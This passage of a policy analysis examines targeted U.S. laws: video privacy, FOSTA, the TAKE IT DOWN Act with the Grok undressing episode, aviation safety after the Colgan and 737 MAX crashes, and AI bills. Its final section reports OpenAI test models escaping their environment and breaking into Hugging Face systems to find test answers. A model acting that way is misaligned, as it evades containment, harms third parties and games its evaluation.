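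This explanation does not fit the past five years. In June 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026), urged the Court to protect only people who rent, buy or subscribe to audiovisual products. The Retail Litigation Center, in *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026), complained of abusive class actions over routine videos that help customers shop. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *Salazar v. Paramount* (2026), warned of a serious restriction on targeted advertising. The Act is still in force despite this opposition, probably in part because, like section 213 of the PATRIOT Act, it has no expiry date. Its opponents may also need Congress less, since five justices could remove much of the threat by reading "consumer" narrowly.

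The Act did leave a gap, since Congress has still not passed a comprehensive privacy law, meaning one set of rules for all sectors. It is harder to show that the Act caused the gap by satisfying legislators who might otherwise have supported something broader. The Act looks more like an example of Congress's habit of protecting records one type at a time than the cause of it. Congress had been doing this for about 17 years before the Bork article. It did so again in 1994, as one title of a large crime act, after opponents of abortion had used driver's licence records to find and harass doctors and patients.

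The privacy scholar Neil Richards considers the Act far-sighted and one of the most important privacy statutes Congress has passed. But in WashU (2026) he points out that even a victory for Salazar would not protect the articles people read or the podcasts, audiobooks and music they listen to.

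## Two targeted platform laws: FOSTA and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress has since passed two more targeted laws that hold online platforms responsible for what their users post. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of April 2018, known as FOSTA, deals with websites that carry advertisements for prostitution. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 deals with intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. Few members of Congress opposed either law. FOSTA passed the House by 388 to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed the House by 409 to 2 and the Senate by unanimous consent.

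### Section 230 and the Backpage scandal

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. If a Facebook post defames someone, that person can sue the author but not Facebook. The protection has never extended to federal criminal law, as Judge Patricia Millett (2023) explains in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States*, but it blocked most private lawsuits and many state prosecutions.

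Until 2010 Craigslist was the leading site for sex advertisements. According to GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), it closed its "adult" section that September under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, and buyers and sellers moved to a rival, Backpage. Some of Backpage's ads offered children, or adults whom traffickers had forced into prostitution. Federal law had let trafficking survivors sue since 2003. But when three women sued Backpage over ads that had offered them for sale when they were minors, a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that section 230 protected the site and said any remedy would have to come from Congress.

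In January 2017 a Senate subcommittee reported that Backpage had deleted words such as "teenage" from ads before publishing them, which hid evidence of a crime and let the company keep the ad fee. The Washington Times (2018) traced FOSTA's passage to the subcommittee's accusations.

FOSTA removed part of the immunity. Survivors can now sue a platform under the federal trafficking law if the platform's own conduct amounts to the federal crime of sex trafficking. That crime includes knowingly helping traffickers and profiting from it. States can prosecute platforms for the same conduct, and their attorneys general can bring civil suits. These changes also applied to conduct before 2018.

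The Act also created a crime, section 2421A. Anyone who runs an online platform "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person" faces up to 10 years in prison. The maximum rises to 25 years if the operator promotes or facilitates the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards the fact that their conduct contributed to sex trafficking. The crime reaches well beyond the scandal because it also covers prostitution between consenting adults, whereas sex trafficking is limited to commercial sex that involves a child or force, fraud or coercion.

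Federal agents seized Backpage on 6 April 2018, five days before President Trump signed FOSTA. The Justice Department charged seven people in a 93-count indictment with money laundering and with facilitating prostitution under a 1960s statute. Prosecutors had already used that statute against Escorts.com and Rentboy.com, according to the ABA Journal's *Backpage indictment unsealed*. Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, pleaded guilty the same week, and a jury convicted three other executives in 2023. Section 230 immunity had blocked survivors' lawsuits, so the part of FOSTA that narrowed the immunity filled a gap in the law. The need for FOSTA's new crime is less clear, because section 230 had never blocked federal prosecutions.

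### A crime that prosecutors rarely charged

GAO counted at least 11 federal criminal cases between 2014 and 2020 against people who ran platforms for commercial sex. Most relied on racketeering and money-laundering laws. By March 2021 the Justice Department had charged the aggravated form of FOSTA's crime once, against the owner of the website CityXGuide, who later pleaded guilty. It had charged the basic form in an earlier case, but the judge acquitted the defendant on that count before the jury considered it. One person had sought damages under the new section, and a court dismissed the suit. Officials told GAO that the law was still new and that the older statutes worked well.

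Many site operators moved their servers and domain names abroad, mostly to Europe. Users scattered across smaller advertising sites, boards where customers review prostitutes, "sugar dating" services and ordinary social media. These changes made investigations harder. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, but foreign operators may ignore them. A formal request through another government can take months or years. A 2019 FBI document described a significant decrease in the bureau's ability to find victims and traffickers after Backpage closed.

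GAO warned that nobody can trace these changes to FOSTA alone, because authorities seized the largest site five days before the law was signed. The move abroad is at least a plausible response to FOSTA's 25-year maximum sentence, but the loss of a cooperative source of evidence follows more directly from the seizure, which would have happened without FOSTA. The migration from Craigslist to Backpage in 2010 also shows that closing the leading site sends this market to other sites even without a new law.

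### Lawful services that closed

Craigslist is a clearer case because it acted before the seizure. Two days after Congress passed the bill, Craigslist removed all its personal ads, including those in non-sexual categories, and named FOSTA as the reason. It also removed its therapeutic services section, where Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, had advertised. He said he lost a substantial number of clients.

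The decision made commercial sense because the personal ads, which were free to post, brought in little or no money, and the word "facilitate" in the Act might cover almost anything that makes prostitution easier. Craigslist could not reliably tell which ads were covert offers of paid sex, and the Act described no procedure that would have protected the company if it misjudged an ad. Some services for sex workers also closed or shrank. One advocacy group abandoned a tool for reporting violent clients, and the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which supports sex workers' health and safety, censored its own publications.

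The best-known survey of the effects on sex workers is *Erased* (2020) by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, of the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling. Of its 98 online respondents, 72 percent said their income had become less stable since April 2018, and about a third reported more violence from clients. A partner organisation surveyed another 38 people who worked mainly on the street. Respondents described losing the websites where they found clients and the tools they used to screen them.

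The samples are small, and people hurt by the changes were probably more likely to respond. A group that opposed the law ran the survey and recruited respondents through its own networks. The survey had no comparison group, and respondents were describing the loss of Backpage together with the effects of FOSTA. It is good evidence that some sex workers suffered in these ways, but poor evidence of how many did or how much harm the statute itself caused. It also provides little evidence about trafficking victims, whom Congress meant to protect.

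### The 2023 ruling and the supporters' reply

Woodhull, Koszyk and three other plaintiffs challenged FOSTA on free speech grounds. In July 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law but read it narrowly. Judge Millett wrote that "facilitate" in criminal law means to aid and abet, so a website's operator must intend to help bring about a particular person's prostitution. The crime does not cover general advocacy, safety advice to sex workers or archives of old web pages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group whose lawyers had helped bring the case, regretted the result but welcomed the narrower reading, and noted that it left many questions open.

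The government itself had argued for this reading, so a broad prosecution elsewhere is less likely, though the ruling does not bind courts in other regions. The ruling came five years after Craigslist made its decision. When a vague criminal statute carries a long prison sentence, companies have to act on the worst plausible reading long before a court can adopt a narrower one.

FOSTA's supporters had promised police better tools against sites used for commercial sex, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021). They can fairly reply that the number of prosecutions is the wrong measure, because a law that scares operators into closing will leave few people to prosecute. Gretta Goodwin, who directed GAO's work on the subject, told Filter in *Federal Watchdog* that it might be premature to call the law useless after three years. She also said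 its longer maximum sentence could give prosecutors a reason to choose it.

The evidence for deterrence is mixed. Representative Ann Wagner, the bill's House sponsor, said in 2018 that the law had eliminated about 90 percent of online sex-trafficking advertising. The Washington Post's fact-checker found that the number of sex ads fell steeply in April, when Backpage closed, but had regained much of that loss by August.

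Supporters can also point to civil suits, since the bill was originally meant to open the courts to survivors, but judges have interpreted FOSTA's exception narrowly. In a case against Reddit, the federal appeals court for the western states held in 2022 that a survivor must show that the platform itself knowingly took part in trafficking. By 2023, Millett noted, every court still deciding the question required actual knowledge. A company like Backpage might have met that test, but a large site that is merely careless usually will not. A suit against Salesforce, which had sold business software to Backpage, survived an appeal in 2023, but the judges held that section 230 did not cover the claim, so the plaintiffs did not need FOSTA's exception. Eric Goldman, who opposes the law, tracks these suits on his blog (2023) and lists wins and losses for both sides.

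### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In October 2023 a boy at a high school in Aledo, Texas, used AI to turn ordinary photographs of several classmates into nude images, which he shared on Snapchat. One of the girls, Elliston Berry, was 14. The images stayed up for almost nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Students in Westfield, New Jersey, did much the same that autumn, and in January 2024 sexual fakes of Taylor Swift drew tens of millions of views on X. Most states had laws against publishing real intimate images without consent, but fewer covered fakes, and no federal law made it a crime to publish either kind.

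Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2024. Congressional leaders added it to a large stopgap spending bill that December, but it was dropped when the package collapsed. It then passed alone, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. This fits Krutz's finding that prominent measures seldom need to be attached to another bill to pass. However, the law takes its central definition, that of an "intimate visual depiction", from a provision in the omnibus spending act for 2022 that let victims sue the person who disclosed an image.

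The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has two main parts. The first made it a crime, from the day the act was signed, to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. If the person is an adult, the publication must also cause harm or be meant to, the image must not be a matter of public concern, and the person must not have voluntarily exposed what it shows in public or commercially. Nearly the same rules apply to "digital forgeries", which are images made or altered with AI or other software that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of children. Threatening to publish is also a crime.

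The second part requires platforms to give people a way to request the removal of such images. A valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a statement of the person's good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Platforms had a year to prepare, and the duty has been in force since 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces it.

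### Enforcement so far

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, who pleaded guilty in April 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and harassed at least six women with real and fake nude images. He sent one woman's co-workers a fabricated video of her having sex with her father, and he made obscene images of local boys. Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a judge sentenced him to 15 years in September. The length of his sentence is a poor guide to the new law's penalties, because most of it must be for the other crimes he pleaded guilty to, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse. The Act's own maximum is two or three years.

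Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes, so the Act gave prosecutors a charge that fit what he had done to the women. By June, a second criminal case had followed, according to Mondaq's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live*.

The government has also used the Act to seize CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which published thousands of fake nude images of famous women. Italian police supplied the tip and French police arrested a suspect in Nice, according to the National Law Review's *Deepfake Site Taken Down by DOJ + DHS* (2026). American investigators of prostitution sites can't count on such foreign help, because many of those sites moved to countries where prostitution is legal.

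The FTC's first step against platforms came shortly before the deadline, when Chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. The agency opened a website for complaints when it began enforcement (FTC, 2026). The next day it warned 12 "nudify" services, which turn photographs of clothed people into nudes, that they seemed to have no process for removal requests (FTC, 2026). Each violation can cost up to $53,088. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims what to do once the 48 hours had passed.

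In his letters, Ferguson also asked platforms to do more than the Act requires. According to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, he said platforms should give each request a tracking number and explain any refusal, and he asked them to consider image-matching software that stops a removed picture from reappearing. A company that expects the FTC to judge whether its efforts were reasonable has a strong motive to agree.

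### The Grok images

The largest test of the Act's scope came before the removal duty took effect. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. From late December 2025, users replied to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images and estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited the feature to paying users, then said in mid-January that it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations.

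Even with the removal duty in force, the Act would have covered only part of this. The group's estimate included pictures of people in swimwear and underwear. An ordinary swimsuit photo probably falls outside the legal definition, which requires nudity or sexual content, as the National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) notes. The Act also punishes publishing an image but not making one, so a tool that delivers a fake nude privately to its user does not violate it. The removal process starts only when a victim finds the image and reports it, which works for a few pictures on a school's Snapchat accounts but much less well for a machine that can produce thousands an hour. The drafters wrote the Act for a person who makes a fake and posts it, but here the platform's own software did both on request.

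Legislators responded with more targeted bills. In January 2026 the Senate passed one that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. Minnesota banned nudification technology itself, and in July xAI sued to block the ban. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) is unsympathetic to Musk but argues that the ban is very badly drafted and the suit is a good one.

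### Could false notices remove lawful material?

Critics expect people to use the 48-hour rule against lawful material they dislike. Copyright law has a similar takedown system, but it lets users file a counter-notice to get a removed post restored, and anyone who knowingly misrepresents a claim may owe damages. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no counter-notice process and no damages for false claims, and it protects platforms that remove an image in good faith even if the image turns out to be lawful.

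Suppose a platform receives 1,000 removal requests and has doubts about 100 of them. Wrongly refusing one could bring a penalty of $53,088, while granting all 100 carries almost no legal risk. With only two days to investigate, a cautious company will grant them all.

The removal duty also covers more than the crime does, and *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises this mismatch. The exceptions for matters of public concern and for voluntary exposure apply only to the crime. A newspaper that posts a photograph of a naked protester on a social network commits no offence, but the protester could still demand its removal. President Trump gave the critics an example in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

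There is no good count of false requests under the Act yet, so the best evidence comes from copyright. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a sample of mostly automated copyright notices and found that nearly a third were questionable. But companies send copyright notices in bulk with software, while a person reporting a nude picture has to sign a statement about a particular image. Moderators can also quickly see whether a picture contains nudity, so false requests against political posts or bad reviews should be easy to refuse. The main difficulty is lawful nudity, such as commercial pornography, because the platform can't tell from the picture whether the person consented.

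Defenders of the Act have a reasonable argument against a counter-notice. Restoring a lawful picture a week late does limited damage, but restoring an intimate image on the word of the person who posted it could harm the victim again. That argument does not apply to a penalty for knowingly false requests, which would not burden honest victims.

### How the two texts differ

| | FOSTA | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
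|---|---|---|
| Who bears the duty | Anyone who owns, manages or operates an online platform | For the crime, whoever publishes the image. For removal, platforms that mainly host users' content or regularly publish such images, but not email or broadband providers |
| Knowledge required | Intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. For survivors' suits, knowledge of trafficking | For the crime, knowing publication. For removal, a valid request is enough |
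| Safeguards | A defence where prostitution is legal, but no procedure that protects a platform | Exceptions to the crime, for instance for medical use and reports to police. Protection for good-faith removal, but no counter-notice or penalty for false requests |
| Remedies | Up to 10 or 25 years in prison, restitution, and suits by survivors and states | Up to two or three years in prison, restitution and forfeiture. FTC penalties for platforms, but no new right for victims to sue |

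FOSTA had a more drastic side effect than the removal rule. This is surprising because a platform must know much more to be liable under FOSTA, which should have made it the safer law for an honest company. A platform can satisfy the TAKE IT DOWN Act by deleting one picture, and it knows exactly when it must do so. Craigslist had no comparable way to comply with FOSTA, and a mistake could have meant prison, so it closed whole sections of its site. Mistakes under the TAKE IT DOWN Act will probably be smaller, more numerous and harder to notice, because each will be a single missing image.

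Drafters of other narrow laws, including some of the frontier AI bills of 2026, face the same choice between a clear duty, which companies may take further than the law requires, and a vague one, which they may avoid by withdrawing a service. A law's text also affects whether anyone can measure its results. FOSTA ordered GAO to report on restitution and damages, and much of what is known about the law's effects comes from that report. The TAKE IT DOWN Act orders no study and does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how many lawful images they remove.

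## Aviation laws after the Colgan Air and Boeing 737 MAX crashes

When an American airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the cause whether or not anyone is proposing a law, so we can use its reports to compare a law with the failure that prompted it. The NTSB can recommend safety rules, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Congress can make them. In 2010 and 2020, Congress passed two major aviation safety laws after crashes. Both are targeted laws with many provisions that passed as part of must-pass bills. The best-known rule in the 2010 law had little to do with what investigators found, while the 2020 law followed a long inquiry.

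### Colgan Air flight 3407

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop from Newark crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. The plane had slowed too much on its approach, and a stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The captain should have lowered the nose, but he pulled back, which caused the stall, and then overrode a second device that was pushing the nose down. The NTSB named his response as the probable cause. It also cited the crew's failure to watch their airspeed, their chatting during the descent, and Colgan's poor procedures for choosing speeds in icy conditions.

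The NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022) lists all 46 of the investigation's conclusions. Several concern fatigue and stall training, which had not prepared crews for unexpected stalls. The first officer had commuted overnight from Seattle and the captain had rested in the airline's crew room. Fatigue had probably impaired both, though investigators could not tell how much it mattered. The captain had also failed four FAA flight tests, three of them before he applied to Colgan, and he disclosed only one of those three. None of the findings concerns the pilots' total flying time, which was 3,379 hours for the captain and 2,244 for the first officer.

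### The 1,500-hour rule

At the time of the Colgan Air crash, a first officer could start at an airline with as few as 250 flight hours, according to *The Airline Safety and FAA Extension Act*, a summary on the House Speaker's website. In October 2009 the House passed a bill that required every airline pilot to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest licence, and at least 1,500 flight hours. The NTSB did not finish its report on the crash until the following February.

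The bill stalled in the Senate. In July 2010 congressional leaders added its provisions to a two-month extension of the FAA's funding, which was about to lapse. The House passed the package on 29 July and the Senate the next day. In *Safety Provisions Include Airline Mandates*, ARSA, a trade association of aircraft repair stations, credited a "highly effective" campaign by the victims' families. It also complained that airlines had to obey some of the new mandates at once, without the usual public rulemaking.

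Much of the rest of the law did follow the investigation. The U.S. Congress' *Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010* (2010) required the FAA to write new limits on pilots' working hours, carry out the NTSB's advice on stall training and create a database of pilots' records, including failed tests. The certificate requirement would take effect after three years even if the FAA missed its deadline for writing the rule, a backstop that most of the deadlines in the Dodd-Frank Act lacked. The FAA finished the rule in July 2013, a few weeks before that date. It did not issue the rule for the records database, the remedy that most directly addressed the captain's undisclosed failures, until 2021.

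Congress also let the FAA give credit for academic courses if the agency judged that they would improve safety more than requiring the full 1,500 hours. Under this provision, the FAA lowered the minimum to 750 hours for military pilots, 1,000 for graduates of approved four-year aviation degrees and 1,250 for those with two-year degrees.

### Evidence on safety, training and pilot supply

Both Colgan pilots had enough hours to meet the rule's requirement by the night of the crash, but the rule would have delayed their hiring. Colgan hired the captain with 618 hours and the first officer with 1,470. The first officer held only a commercial certificate, so she would also have had to pass the test for the higher one. The NTSB found that the captain had not built good instrument-flying skills early in his career, which gives the rule's supporters some reason to want a longer apprenticeship.

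The first officer's record also shows that total hours can be a crude measure of experience. She had worked as a flight instructor in Arizona, and only six of her 1,470 hours were in actual instrument conditions (cloud or poor visibility). Minutes before the crash, she told the captain that she had never seen icing before she joined Colgan. Another 30 hours in Arizona could have met the minimum without giving her more experience in such weather. The law directed the FAA to require enough experience in difficult conditions, but pilots may still earn the required instrument hours in simulated conditions.

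Soon after the law passed, Werfelman (2010), in *Counting the Hours*, reported that some safety specialists doubted it would help as much as its supporters hoped. The FAA's economic analysis of the 2013 rule found no measurable relationship between the 1,500-hour minimum and accidents. The Pilot Source Study, a university project that examined training records at regional airlines, found that first officers hired after the rule took effect had more flight hours than their predecessors but needed more extra training and were less likely to complete the course. Their skills may have grown stale during a year or two of teaching beginners in small planes. Airlines were also hiring quickly and may have become less selective, and performance in training is only a rough predictor of accidents.

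The victims' families and the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, cite the accident record to defend the hours rule. Most of the fatal American airline crashes in the six years up to Colgan involved regional carriers. Afterwards no American passenger airline had a major fatal crash for almost 16 years, until a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025. But airlines also adopted new fatigue limits and stall training in those years, so we cannot tell from the record how much the hours rule contributed. European airlines hire first officers with around 200 hours, after more structured training, and their record is not clearly worse. The evidence that the rule improved safety is therefore weak, though major crashes are so rare that even a useful rule might have no measurable effect on the statistics.

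Regional airlines blame the rule for a shortage of pilots. Faye Malarkey Black, who heads their trade association, said in May 2026 that the industry had at one point parked almost a thousand jets, according to CAPA's *Regional Airline Association CEO* (2026). She added that major airlines were again hiring pilots faster than the country was producing them. The unions blame low pay instead. Colgan's first officer had earned $15,800 in the year before the crash, and in 2022 several regional airlines attracted recruits by raising starting pay to about $90 an hour. Both explanations are probably right. A longer route to the job makes pilots scarcer, which raises wages, and higher pay for junior pilots may be the rule's clearest side effect.

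The association's current campaign is about the cost of training, which Black put at up to $200,000, about $80,000 more than federal student loans cover on average. The association supports a bill that would expand federal aid, according to Halldale's *Bill Aims to Close Pilot Training Gap*. Changing the hours rule would have a limited effect on training costs, because trainees pay most of them before they reach 250 hours and then usually earn money as instructors.

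Attempts to loosen the rule have failed. In 2022 the FAA refused to let Republic Airways hire graduates of the airline's own academy once they had 750 hours. In 2023 a House committee proposed counting more simulator time toward the requirement, but Congress left the proposal out of the aviation act it passed in 2024. The rule is still in force (Cowley, 2026, *What Is The 1500-Hour Rule For Pilots?*).

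### How Boeing's employees certified the 737 MAX

Before airlines can use a new aircraft model, the FAA must certify that the design meets its safety rules. It has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the work on its behalf. The practice is more than 50 years old and common in other countries, and these employees often know the product better than any government engineer could. Since 2005 the FAA has delegated more of this work to units inside the companies. Members of Boeing's unit acted for the FAA while working for Boeing. This conflict of interest also comes up in debates about outside audits of AI developers.

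The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, was an update of a 1960s design. Its larger engines made it less stable in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta before the plane crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019 the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157. Both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash.

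### The House inquiry and the 2020 Act

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months, held five hearings and collected about 600,000 pages of records. Its findings are in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but its main findings rest on documents from Boeing and the FAA.

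According to the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". The staff therefore planned to describe it as an addition to an older system, and an employee who represented the FAA agreed. In a simulator test the year before, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, compared with the four seconds or less assumed in federal guidelines, and had found the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that any of the four FAA representatives at Boeing who knew of this test told the agency.

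In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Within hours, FAA officials who did not know about the redesign agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. That November, Boeing surveyed its employees who represented the FAA, and 39 percent of respondents reported "undue pressure". The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour on other safety questions.

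These findings suggest that delegation was only part of the problem. FAA engineers could hardly have judged the final version of MCAS if nobody had told them about it, whoever was formally responsible for checking it. Boeing and the FAA replied that the certification had followed the regulations, which supported the case for new legislation. The committee answered that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the regulations needed to be fixed.

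That September, within weeks of the report, members of both parties introduced a bill in the House. Congress passed the final version, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, as part of the omnibus spending act of 27 December 2020. Most of its main provisions correspond to particular findings.

| What the inquiry found | What the Act did |
|---|---|
| Boeing played down MCAS and kept it out of the pilots' manual | Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command |
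| Employees who represented the FAA felt pressure and did not pass on concerns | The FAA approves each new member of the company's unit, and the company must report interference with them |
| Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly to a fault they had never heard of | Once the FAA has issued regulations, manufacturers must base assumptions about response times on tests or other technical evidence |
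| Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training | Manufacturers may not offer buyers financial incentives tied to pilot training before the FAA has set the requirements |
| The MAX lacked a modern system for alerting the crew to faults | After two years, the FAA could not certify a new airliner without one |
| Safety culture was weak at Boeing | An expert panel would review it, and manufacturers would have to adopt safety management systems |

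The rule on interference is narrower than the problem in Boeing's survey. The U.S. Code defines interference as "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats, or as other duties that conflict with the work for the FAA. Pressure at Boeing was often subtler, such as the countdown clock that senior managers on the MAX programme kept in their conference room. The unit's members still work for Boeing, so the Act limited the conflict of interest but did not end it.

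### The deadline for cockpit alerts

Since the early 1980s, most new airliner designs have had a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The 737 MAX lacks one because the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that adding it would be impractical and too expensive. The House committee thought such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

The 2020 Act required the system for any certificate issued after 27 December 2022. The FAA had already certified the two main versions, the MAX 8 and MAX 9, so the deadline affected only the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10, which were still under review as the date approached. Boeing suggested that it might cancel the MAX 10 and argued that pilots who moved between versions with different alerts would be less safe. Victims' relatives and the union of American Airlines pilots opposed extending the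 deadline.

Congress changed the rule in the spending act of 29 December 2022. It exempted any aircraft whose maker had applied for a certificate before 27 December 2020, which covered both versions of the MAX. In exchange, Boeing must pay for two improvements across the MAX fleet. One is a calculated estimate of the plane's angle to the air, which can be compared with the readings from the two physical sensors. The other is a way to switch off stall and overspeed warnings, so that a false alarm does not distract the crew.

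This compromise was better for safety than the rider that removed most of Dodd-Frank's swaps rule. The original deadline would have left every MAX 8 and MAX 9 unchanged, while the amendment improves them all, though by less than a full alerting system would. Its weakness is the timetable, which runs from the certification of the MAX 10, so the delay in approving that version also delayed the safety improvements to the others. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). New MAX jets therefore need the improvements from October 2027, and older ones can fly without them until October 2029, more than ten years after the Ethiopian crash.

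### The door plug and what followed

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 shortly after take-off, but nobody died. Boeing factory workers had removed the panel during a repair and put it back without its four bolts. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's poor training and supervision of its workers. It also found that the FAA, through its inspections, had failed to make Boeing fix a recurring problem with removed parts.

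Most of the 2020 Act concerns how companies design planes, but this was a fault in how Boeing built one. The House committee's report had already described how Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, warned his general manager about safety four months before the Lion Air crash and suggested that a military operation with such problems would stop production. The Act's main remedy for such problems was the safety management system, a formal procedure for finding hazards and tracking whether they have been fixed. The 2010 law had already ordered the FAA to require one from airlines, and Boeing had promised to adopt one in a 2015 settlement with the agency. But the FAA did not finish the rule for manufacturers, which have until 2027 to comply, until April 2024.

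The expert panel was also late. The FAA appointed it two years after the Act passed, and it reported in February 2024, seven weeks after the door-plug accident. It found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety, and said that employees who represented the FAA could still face retaliation. Neither of these two remedies was fully in place at the time of the accident, so the accident is poor evidence of whether they work. It does suggest that the Act did little for factory safety in its first three years.

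The FAA's strongest responses relied on powers it already had. It limited MAX production to 38 planes a month and later sought $3.1 million in fines, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. It raised the limit in October 2025 but kept its inspectors in Boeing's plants, Fortune (2025) reported. The agency had also issued the final certificate for every new MAX itself since 2019. In September 2025 it returned some of this work to Boeing, and the two began issuing certificates in alternate weeks, according to the FAA (2025).

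The Act has had more effect on design. The FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review, and said it had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and human factors. It had also required Boeing to redesign an engine anti-ice system that could overheat and weaken the surrounding structure, a hazard unrelated to MCAS. According to Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026), the MAX 10 was the first airliner certified under the Act's full requirements and needed nearly 1,000 test flights. The FAA now examines new designs more closely, which has delayed Boeing by years. It is too early to know whether this will prevent crashes.

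### Investigation before legislation

The House chose the 1,500-hour figure within eight months of the Colgan crash. The figure was easy to explain and campaign for, and legislators could choose it without knowing why the captain had pulled back on the controls. The 2020 Act came 21 months after the second MAX crash. By then, investigators had found emails, minutes and surveys documenting hidden software and pressure on employees, so the drafters could write rules about both.

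Waiting was also easier in 2019. The FAA had grounded the MAX, so passengers were not at risk from it while the committee worked, and Boeing had reason to cooperate because it wanted the plane back in service. After the Colgan crash, there was no single aircraft to ground, because investigators found nothing wrong with the plane and the weaknesses in training and rest were spread across the industry. Congress could still have passed the fatigue and records measures first and waited for the NTSB's report before setting the number of flight hours.

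Provisions that fit the cause of a crash more closely did not last longer. The 1,500-hour minimum has survived for 16 years with the support of victims' families and unions whose members benefit from it. Congress rewrote the alerting deadline two years after setting it, because the requirement threatened a single large manufacturer on a fixed date. The inquiry gave legislators good reasons to want better alerts, but they could not learn from it when the FAA would finish reviewing the last two versions of the 737 MAX.

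## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and the targeted bills that followed

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that AI models it was testing internally had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had told them to attack another company.

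Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Two other targeted bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act, address closely related problems. None of the three is law. The incident is well documented, so we can check whether each bill would have applied to it.

### A text older than the disclosure

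Lieu and Moran could act within two days because they already had a draft. The copy of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and eight days before OpenAI said its own models were responsible. The incident drew attention to an existing proposal, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

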